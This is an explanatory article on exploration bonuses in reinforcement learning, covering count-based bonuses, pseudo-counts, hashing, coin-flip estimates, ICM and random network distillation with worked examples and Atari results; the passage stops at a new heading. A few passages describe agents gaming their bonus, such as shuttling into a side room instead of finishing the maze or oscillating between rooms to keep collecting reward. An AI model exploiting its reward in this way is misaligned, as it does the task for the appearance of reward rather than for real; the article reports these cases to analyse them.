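# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and whether they last

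## What an exploration bonus is, and what it would mean for one to last

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward the agent gets for doing something new or informative, such as entering a part of a game it has rarely seen or encountering an event it failed to predict. Researchers add these bonuses because an agent that explores too little often settles on mediocre behaviour, and sometimes never finds any reward at all. A bonus can lead an agent to its first useful behaviour, but whether the agent keeps exploring after that depends on where its tendency to explore comes from.

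### A maze with one reward

An agent starts in a maze with ten junctions in a row. At each junction it can go north, south, east or west. One direction leads onward, and the other three return the agent to the start. The junction where the agent stands is the state, and the direction it takes is the action. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reaching the exit beyond the tenth junction gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. This is the task reward, which the designer wants the agent to maximize. Many papers call it the extrinsic reward.

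Later rewards usually count for less. The designer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent learns to maximize the return, a sum in which the reward at step t has the weight γ^t:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that makes ten correct moves gets a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. If it slips at the tenth junction and has to start over, it needs twenty moves and gets about 0.14.

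An untrained agent moves at random. Its chance of making ten correct moves in a row is one in 4¹⁰, roughly one in a million, and on average it makes about 1.4 million moves before it first reaches the exit. Until then every return is zero and the learning rule has nothing to strengthen. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the problem of delayed rewards, where a non-zero signal may come only after a long sequence of actions. Random search becomes impractical when an agent must get a long sequence right from beginning to end, as it must here because wrong moves send it back to the start. In a plain corridor ten steps long, without those drops, an agent wandering left and right reaches the far end after about a hundred moves.

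Real tasks can be like this. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches an exit. Simple random exploration, such as taking a random action some small fraction of the time, works well where almost every action brings a reward, but the survey describes it as nearly useless in games like this one. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that can move a ball only by using a joystick to steer a toy crane into it. If the robot earns reward only when the ball moves, random arm movements will rarely earn any, because most of them never touch the joystick.

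Hints for the agent, such as a small reward for getting closer to the exit, can be hard to design. To measure the true distance, the designer needs the shortest path, and Aubret and colleagues point out that finding it amounts to solving the navigation problem. Straight-line distance is easy to compute but can mislead. Oudeyer gives the example of an infant who stretches a hand towards a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. Stretching brings the hand closer to the sweets but leads the infant away from the solution, which is to fetch a chair.

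### The bonus formula

An exploration bonus needs no knowledge of where the exit is. In its common form it is one added term:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The number β is the bonus weight. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum like this as the main way to combine the two rewards. The learning algorithm receives a single number and treats both parts of it the same way.

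Suppose the bonus for reaching a junction is 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it, and β is 0.1. The agent earns 0.1 the first time it reaches the second junction, long before it has any real chance of reaching the exit. If it learns the way there, its next random move has a one in four chance of reaching the third junction, compared with one in sixteen from the start. In the ideal case, the agent can reach the exit by learning one such step at a time, each with a one in four chance of success, instead of relying on a one in a million run of random moves.

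By the hundredth visit, the same junction gives a reward of 0.001, while the exit gives 1 every time. This dependence on the agent's own history is the clearest sign that a reward is a bonus. In their 2022 survey, Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Such a reward can be based on visit counts, prediction error, or empowerment, which is roughly how much the agent's actions influence what it will observe next.

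### Randomness and policy entropy

An agent can also explore with no bonus at all, simply because its policy is random. The standard measure of that randomness is policy entropy, H, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when one action is certain:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in a given state, and the sum runs over all the actions. If a policy has two actions, each with probability 0.5, its entropy is one bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.08 bits when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Four equally likely directions in the maze give two bits, the most that four actions allow. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which turns one bit into 0.69.

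High entropy and good exploration are different things. The agent that moves at random in the maze has the highest possible entropy, but it keeps returning to the first few junctions. An agent that always takes the direction it has tried least, and breaks ties in a fixed order, has zero entropy and searches the maze methodically. So a fall in entropy does not by itself show that an agent has stopped exploring, though it comes close to showing this when the agent has no other source of exploration.

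### From curious controllers to a typology

Exploration bonuses are older than deep learning. Oudeyer traces them back to work by Andreae and Andreae in 1978 and by Richard Sutton in 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a design for a curious agent that later research often returned to. The agent has a world model, a module that predicts the next input from the current input and action. In the simplest version, the agent earns reward whenever the prediction is wrong. By design, this reward fades as the model improves and its errors shrink, so the agent moves on to whatever it cannot yet predict.

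It had a flaw that Schmidhuber saw at once. Where the environment contains real chance, the errors never go away and neither does the reward. He therefore paid the agent for changes in the reliability of its predictions, as estimated by a separate confidence module:

r(t) = r_ext(t) + Δo_C(t)

The first term is the task reward, if there is any, and the second is the latest change in estimated reliability. This is the bonus formula with β equal to 1. The algorithm also picks a random action some of the time, so it combines a bonus with a random policy. Schmidhuber tested the method in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test was small and measured only how well the agent modelled its world, so it doesn't show whether curiosity would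 have helped with a task.

The field's name, "intrinsic motivation", comes from psychology, as do words like "curiosity" and "boredom". Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake. Barto recounts that hungry rats, under certain conditions, would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no reward. These findings conflicted with Clark Hull's drive theory, which was influential in the 1940s and early 1950s and traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger. On that theory, exploration could be rewarding only because it had led to food or safety in the past.

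In Barto's account, a signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its power as a reward unless food keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore kept its power without food. That is good evidence that the animals explored because exploring was itself rewarding. It also suggests a way to test machines, by removing the external reward and checking whether the agent still explores.

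In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic motivation" means only a reward that a program computes, with no claim that the program enjoys anything. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) organized the growing number of schemes into a formal typology. In a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does homework to get a dream job later has an internal reason, but it is extrinsic because the job is a separate outcome. The follow-up also classifies computed rewards by what they compare. Knowledge-based rewards compare the robot's predictions with what it then senses, and competence-based rewards compare the goals it chooses for itself with how far it reaches them. A further class, morphological rewards, depends only on relations among the robot's current sensor and motor signals and uses no long-term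 knowledge.

The grouping matters for how long each reward lasts. Rewards based on a learned model are typically "adaptive", meaning that the same situation earns a different amount at different stages of the robot's development, while morphological rewards are typically "fixed". Barto doubts that a sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and puts them on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success.

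### Once exploitation pays

Even in people, "lasting" curiosity can mean more than one thing. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) lists five properties of the desire to know a particular thing, including that it stops when satisfied and that it is transient. In the paper's example, a reader finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. The reader doesn't want to buy the same book again, but the habit of looking for new ones has grown stronger. Likewise, a machine's bonus at one junction can vanish while the rule that assigns bonuses stays in place.

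Once the agent has learned the route through the maze, exploitation, which means using the best behaviour found so far, brings a return of 0.39 on every run. A tendency to explore could remain in four places.

One thing that could last is an exploratory drive, a standing reward for exploring that the agent receives whether or not exploring helps with the task. Suppose the bonuses on the familiar route have shrunk to almost nothing, and add a side room next to the start, one move in and one move out. A visit delays the exit by two moves, which lowers the return from the task by about 0.07. With β at 0.1 and a bonus of 1/n, the first visit earns 0.1 and is worth the delay. The second would earn only 0.05 and is not, so a drive that fades may stop affecting behaviour. Now suppose the side room gives 0.1 on every visit. An agent that shuttles in and out collects a return of about 0.53, more than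 the exit offers, so it has no reason to leave, and the drive may crowd out the task. Whether a drive lasts depends on whether the term stays in the reward and whether β times the bonus stays large enough to change behaviour once the agent is receiving the task reward. Even then, the reward shapes the policy only during training, after which the agent keeps whatever habits the bonus has left in it.

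Randomness in the policy can fade for a different reason. Training shifts probability towards the actions that led to reward, which tends to lower entropy. In language models the fall can be steep enough that researchers call it entropy collapse. In the maze, an agent that knows the route perfectly but makes one move in ten at random gets through without a mistake only about 46 per cent of the time, so training favours less randomness. Whether the randomness lasts therefore depends on whether something keeps entropy from falling as the agent is rewarded for correct actions.

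An exploratory strategy explores because the information it gains raises later task reward. Suppose a designer trains one agent on thousands of mazes, each with its exit in a different place. With no bonus and little randomness, the agent may learn to check the corridors in a sensible order, remember what it found, and then go straight to the exit. It stops exploring once it knows the way, as it should. The agent's readiness to explore again in the next maze is what has to last, and that depends on whether there is still something useful to find out.

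The remaining place is the designer's training schedule, which is outside the agent. Designers often reduce β, or the share of random actions, step by step as training goes on. Annealing means any gradual reduction in exploration during training, whether a schedule imposes it or the bonus decays by itself. When a schedule removes exploration, its disappearance doesn't show what the agent would have done without the schedule.

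An agent that turns into a side corridor may be collecting a bonus, acting at random, or looking for an exit it expects to need, and watching it once isn't enough to tell which. Researchers can distinguish these cases by experiment. If they set β to zero and continue training, exploration that depended on the bonus should fade. If they make the agent always take its most probable action, random exploration stops at once. If they move the exit, an agent with a learned strategy should start to search again, while one that has only memorized the route will keep walking to the exit's old location.

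## Bonuses for rarely visited states

The maze agent's bonus of 1/n shrank with every visit, but nothing in the example justified that rate. If a bonus shrinks too fast, it stops mattering before the agent has learned enough, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent keeps exploring instead of doing the task. Theorists worked out a suitable rate first for slot machines, where the agent doesn't move between states, and then for small mazes. Much of the later research is about how to count visits when the agent sees a new screen at almost every step.

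### Optimism at the slot machines

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown average payouts and chooses one to play at each turn. A standard solution is UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analysed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The gambler plays each machine once and from then on always plays the machine with the highest score:

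score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on the machine being scored. Payouts lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has paid 0.8 on average over 85 plays, and machine B has paid 0.4 on average over 15. Their scores are 1.13 and 1.18, so the gambler plays B next, although its average payout is half of A's.

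This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The added term is a margin for error, so the score is roughly the highest average payout consistent with the evidence. If B is better than it looks, the gambler finds out and profits. If it isn't, a few more plays shrink its margin until A has the higher score again.

UCB1 never stops exploring. Because ln t keeps rising, a neglected machine's score rises until the gambler tries it again, though these checks become rarer and their share of all plays shrinks toward zero. They add to the regret, the expected payout that the gambler loses compared with always playing the best machine. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* credits Lai and Robbins with the proof that regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of plays, and shows that simple rules can achieve logarithmic regret at every point in time.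 Cesa-Bianchi, in the slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the bound for UCB1 as (8K/Δ) ln t + 5K, where K is the number of machines and Δ is the gap between the true averages of the best machine and the next best. For two machines with true averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the bound is about 378 after 10,000 plays and 563 after a million.

### From machines to states

In a maze, an action also decides where the agent stands next, and the least familiar place may be ten moves away. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied a family of methods for this harder case. A Markov decision process is the formal name for a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The version with a bonus, MBIE-EB, keeps a table N(s,a) of how often the agent has taken each action in each state.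 Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give its central equation, which in words and symbols is:

V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state) + β/√N(s,a) ]

V(s), the value of state s, is the return the agent can expect from there, and R̂ is the average reward it has received so far. The agent uses its own records to estimate where each action leads. Since the value of each state depends on the value of the next, the bonus for a rarely tried action deep in the maze raises the value of every junction on the way to it, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach it. Many later methods count only visits to states and add a bonus of β/√N(s).

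The bonus uses a square root because the likely error of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore reflects how wrong the agent's estimates may still be. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus no larger than β/N, like the 1/n in the maze, shrinks too fast to provide the same guarantee.

That guarantee is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than the best policy stays below a polynomial in the size of the environment and the precision the designer asks for. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) brings together several algorithms with such bounds. A cubic bound, for example, grows eightfold when the number of junctions in the maze doubles. Random search has no polynomial bound,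 because ten more junctions would make it take about a million times longer.

The bound can still be very large, and the bad steps can occur at any time. MBIE-EB also has to recompute all its values at every step, which Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) describe in *#Exploration* as practical only for small, finite sets of states. Because the guarantee requires all but a bounded number of steps to be nearly optimal for the task, exploration that sacrifices much task reward has to end.

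### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A table of counts is little use in an Atari game. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, which still leaves 8¹⁷⁶⁴ possible images, a number with almost 1,600 digits. The agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every screen gets the full bonus, and the bonus doesn't help the agent choose where to explore.

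They replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens it has trained on. Theirs predicts each pixel from neighbouring pixels above and to the left, so a new screen that resembles old ones gets a fairly high probability. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were a simple tally, ρ would be the screen's count N̂ divided by the total count n̂, and one more observation would add one to each:

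ρ = N̂ / n̂

ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen has appeared 2 times in 100, ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula returns exactly 2. The formula also works for screens the agent has never seen. If a new screen closely resembles earlier ones, so that training on it raises its probability only from 0.010 to 0.011, its pseudo-count is about 10. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, because the model had trained on little that resembled the screen.

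The size of this jump is close to the improvement in the agent's predictions, which Schmidhuber rewarded in 1991. Bellemare and colleagues proved, under some conditions on the model, that 1/√N̂ is at least as large as the logarithm of ρ′/ρ, which measures that improvement. They also tested pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly linearly with the real count but stayed well below it.

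In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ estimates how many times it has seen a screen. The bonus for a new screen is therefore 0.5. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without a bonus had visited two. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. One run consistently scored 6,600.

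The learning algorithm mattered too. The researchers trained the agent partly on the full returns from its own games, so that a bonus quickly affected the estimated value of much earlier moves. Without these returns, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. A3C, a different learning algorithm, averaged only 142 points with the bonus after 200 million frames, or 1,127 if losing a life did not count as the end of a game.

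Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, replaced the older density model with a neural network called PixelCNN and reached a higher top score in 52 of 57 Atari games. But the network did not learn at the steadily falling rate that the formula assumes. To make the counts grow properly, they multiplied the logarithm of ρ′/ρ by 0.1/√n, where n is the total number of network updates across all screens. The same jump in probability therefore produces a bonus about a third as large after a million updates as after ten thousand, even if the screen is new. Part of the bonus's decline thus depends only on how long training has run, as it does when a designer anneals the bonus on a schedule.

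### Hash codes and coin flips

Tang and colleagues returned to keeping counts in a table, but they counted hash codes instead of individual states. A hash function turns each screen into a short code, and the agent receives a bonus of β divided by the square root of the number of times that code has come up. The simplest version multiplies the pixel values by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs, so similar screens tend to share a code. How long the bonus lasts depends on the length of the code. Short codes group different places together, so the bonus for a place can become negligible before the agent gets there. With very long codes, almost every screen counts as new.

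On four simulated control tasks with rare rewards, hashing let the agent reach the goal every time, while the same algorithm with random noise in its actions failed completely. The Atari results depended on the hash code. In Frostbite, a code learned by a neural network raised the average score from 2,869 to 5,214. In Montezuma's Revenge, a code computed from raw pixels scored 0, the learned code 75, and a hand-designed summary of object positions 238. All three are far below the pseudo-count agent's 3,439, but the scores aren't directly comparable because Tang and colleagues used a learning algorithm with the disadvantage of not reusing old experience. A3C with pseudo-counts, which has the same disadvantage, scored 142.

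*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) presents a way to count visits without a table or a density model. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips a fair coin and records +1 or −1. After one visit, the square of the average of that state's records is 1. After two visits, the average is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 otherwise, so its expected square is 1/2. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n.

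The program trains a neural network to predict the flips from the screen instead of storing them separately for each state. Since a fair coin is unpredictable, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips for that state. Squaring this output gives an estimate of 1/N, and the square root of that estimate is the bonus. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the method flips many at each visit. An untrained network tends to output values near zero for an unfamiliar screen, which would make the screen look well explored. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a second, frozen random network so that the count starts near one.

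In a grid world with known true counts, the coin-flip estimates were accurate, while PixelCNN gave states visited once the same bonus as states visited 25 times. That inaccuracy may matter less than it seems, since all the exploration methods tested scored about the same in the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge. The coin-flip bonus did better than random network distillation, a popular bonus based on prediction error, in a version that was more likely to ignore the agent's chosen action and repeat its last one. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies the coin-flip technique to a language model's prompts and responses.

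### How the payment decays

With β equal to 1, a single state pays as follows:

| Visits | Bonus on that visit | Total so far | Average per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,998.5 | 0.002 |

If the bonus on the kth visit to a state is 1/√k, the total after n visits is close to 2√n, because 1/√k is nearly equal to 2√k − 2√(k−1) and the sum of those differences is 2√n. The total has no upper limit, but the average bonus per visit approaches zero.

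An agent chooses its next move based on future rewards, regardless of how much it has already collected. In the maze, a visit to the side room delays the task reward, which reduces its value by about 0.074. A bonus of 1/√N exceeds that loss for the first 184 visits, and a bonus of 1/N for only the first 13. Raising β to 10 would extend the 184 visits to more than 18,000, because the number of worthwhile visits under the square-root rule grows with the square of β. Exploration can therefore continue for a very long time in training before it stops.

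Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts (N̂) with A3C to compare bonuses proportional to 1/√N̂ and 1/N̂ across 60 Atari games. By 200 million frames, the 1/√N̂ bonus was ahead of training with no bonus, while the 1/N̂ bonus did poorly. They suspected that the 1/N̂ bonus fell too abruptly, but said this needed more experiments.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) considers an agent that maximises only the bonus, without discounting. In the paper's example, which has four possible observations, every policy has an infinite total bonus and a long-run average of zero, so neither measure can rank the policies. Over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, the totals differ, but the policies with the highest totals watch a randomly changing display and skip the one action that would answer an open question about the world.

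Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treats the vanishing of the bonus as a defect, arguing that a bonus for novelty cannot sustain exploration. This objection is weak in a small maze that never changes, because by the time the bonus is small, the agent has little left to learn there and the PAC-MDP guarantee requires it to turn to the task. The objection is stronger when the maze can change. An agent that has visited a corridor 10,000 times earns a bonus of 0.01 for going back, even if a new passage has opened at the far end, unless the designer resets the counts.

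## Bonuses for prediction error

A bonus based on prediction error, unlike one based on visit counts, would respond to a new passage in a familiar corridor. The agent predicts a wall, sees an opening, and receives a bonus for the error, however many times it has been there before. But it must first return to the corridor for some other reason, because it can't detect the change from a distance.

The basic loop is the simplest version of Schmidhuber's 1991 design, with a neural network as the predictor. At every step, the program gives the agent a bonus equal to the squared difference between the predicted screen and the actual next screen. It then trains the predictor on the result, so familiar events stop producing a bonus.

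If each visit removes a tenth of the remaining prediction error, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.12 after ten visits and below 0.01 after 22, whereas a bonus of 1/√N takes 10,000 visits to fall to 0.01. The rate depends on how fast the predictor learns. Unlike the square root in MBIE-EB, it isn't tied to how wrong the agent's value estimates may still be. A neural network also generalizes, so training on one corridor can reduce the bonus in similar corridors the agent has never entered.

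### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting every pixel is hard, and much of the effort is wasted. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will go, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. They wanted a bonus that responds to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, and to nothing else.

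Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current screen into a list of 288 numbers, called features, and does the same for the next screen.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took between them. The program trains the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess.
3. A forward model takes the first list and the action the agent really took, and predicts the second list.
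4. The agent receives a bonus in proportion to the squared error of that prediction.

In symbols, with φ(s′) for the features of the next screen, φ̂(s′) for the forward model's prediction of them, and η for a scaling constant:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model filters out details that don't help identify the agent's action. The way the walls shift on the screen helps distinguish a left turn from a right turn, but the leaves don't, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also rules out a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every screen the same features. Prediction would then be perfect and the bonus zero, but the inverse model couldn't identify the action from identical features.

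Pathak and colleagues tested ICM with the A3C learning algorithm in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game in which the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the shortest route to the vest took 270 steps, A3C without a bonus never learned the task, while agents with ICM or a pixel-prediction bonus did. At 350 steps, only ICM succeeded, with a perfect score in two-thirds of its runs. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in the 270-step task, ICM still achieved a perfect score and the pixel-based agent did much worse. The inverse model should handle this kind of noise best, because it was unrelated to the agent's actions. The researchers also gave agents random numbers as bonuses instead of prediction errors, and none of those agents reached the vest.

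In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except the ICM bonus learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It never got past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, so it never received the bonus for prediction errors on the other side.

The same experiments show what can happen when the bonus runs out. The policy learned on Level 1 covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 without further training, but only 98 after more training there with the bonus alone. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it couldn't pass and already knew everything up to there, so its bonus was almost zero and its policy slowly degenerated. They compare this to boredom. In VizDoom, however, the learned behaviour was useful later. An agent that had explored one map for the bonus alone learned to find the vest on a new map faster than one that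 started from scratch with both rewards.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. They recorded the game score but never used it in training. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because knowing when a game ends can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

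The researchers compared four sets of features for the forward model to predict. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, did no better than features from an inverse model or from an encoder with fixed random weights. Agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-model features and in 70 per cent with random features.

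Random features have the advantage of staying the same. When an encoder is still learning, its output for a familiar screen keeps changing, which can create prediction errors where nothing is new. Burda and colleagues point out that inverse-model features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. They could leave out the other driver's vehicle, for example, since it reveals little about the agent's own action. But inverse-model features transferred better to a new Mario level with different colours.

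In Breakout, a curiosity bonus can lead an agent to score points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns bonuses by hitting more bricks. Losing its last life restores the original wall, which it already predicts well, so it learns to stay alive. In Mario, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. In Pong, when both players were trained with the same kind of bonus, the rallies became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

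In other games, curiosity had little to do with the score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents could do worse than random play. The 75 per cent figure is only a comparison with random play, which is a low standard. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as often as it does because game designers place new things along the route to success. In a maze without this design, a television that the agent could switch to random channels drastically slowed learning.

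### A fixed random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) keeps the random encoder but no longer predicts the future. The paper gives four causes of prediction error: the predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may depend on chance, the predictor may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may fail to find the best predictor. Only the first is a good reason to explore. More data would remove this kind of uncertainty, so it is called reducible or epistemic, while uncertainty from chance is called irreducible or aleatoric.

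Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that both look at the agent's current screen. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent visits, and its error is the bonus:

bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

f(s) is the target's output for screen s, and f̂(s) is the predictor's. The target's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for a given screen, so chance can't make it unpredictable. The designer can also give the predictor enough capacity to match the target. The remaining error is large mainly on screens unlike those the predictor has trained on, so RND serves a similar purpose to a visit count.

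If a predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, the bonus would disappear even on screens the agent had never seen. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error was high with few training examples of that digit and fell with more, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

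Two further parts of the method deal with the size and timing of the bonus. Raw errors vary greatly between games and over the course of training, so the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's bonus returns vary. The program also keeps separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward, and adds them together:

V = V_task + V_bonus

Separate estimates let "game over" affect the two rewards differently. The bonus estimate continues into the next game, because if dying ended all future bonuses, the agent would become too cautious to try a dangerous jump into an unexplored room. The task estimate stops at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Separate estimates also allow separate discount factors. The best setting used 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus, which gives a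 task reward 500 steps away a weight of 0.61 and a bonus at the same distance a weight of less than 0.01. When both estimates stopped at death, a single combined estimate did slightly better, so having two estimates did not help by itself.

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, without a bonus. Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames. When the researchers kept the rest of the method but had the predictor forecast the random features of the next screen, the score was 400. The game in these tests sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the forecasting agent could never tell whether one more step would take it across the boundary between two rooms. It moved back and forth between them and kept receiving the bonus.

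RND also scored far higher than PPO in Venture and Private Eye, but the two were close in Gravitar and Solaris, and neither scored anything in Pitfall!. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, RND rarely completed the first level, which has six doors and four keys that each work only once. To save keys for the last two doors, the player must leave two easy ones closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small to encourage this.

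Once the RND agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept exploring by interacting with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which would keep the predictor's error high. By then, this exploration did little to help with the task.

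### Sixty games under one protocol

Papers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so it is hard to know from their scores how much each bonus contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented in 2020), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a probability that, in these experiments, fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over the first million frames. The agents with bonuses used the same schedule.

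These are the average scores on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classified as hard to explore with rare rewards:

| Game | ε-greedy only | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
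| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −36 | −2 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus raised the score a great deal, but RND scored only slightly higher than the older pseudo-counts. In the other six games, no bonus gave a clear improvement. Across all 60 games, gains in some roughly cancelled losses in others. Pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028, while RND lowered the score in Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675.

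A record in Montezuma's Revenge is therefore weak evidence that a method explores well in general. Researchers had often used that game to choose settings such as the bonus weight, which could have favoured results on it. But when Ali Taïga and colleagues chose settings for pseudo-counts and RND on five easier games, the overall result was the same. Some of the apparent progress came from better learning algorithms. Most of the hard games were classed as hard because an older algorithm with ε-greedy exploration had failed at them, but Rainbow with the same exploration did not. Rainbow also replays rare, informative experiences more often, which may have some of the same effect as a bonus.

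The comparison still found a sixfold gain in Montezuma's Revenge, so it doesn't show that bonuses are useless. It also tested RND without some of its original parts. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the work, that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques critical to RND's final performance. They expected that those techniques might help the other bonuses too.

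When the researchers extended training to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and in Montezuma's Revenge only RND improved. They suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent stops making progress. By that stage the agent takes only one action in a hundred at random, so it explores little without the bonus.

### BYOL-Explore

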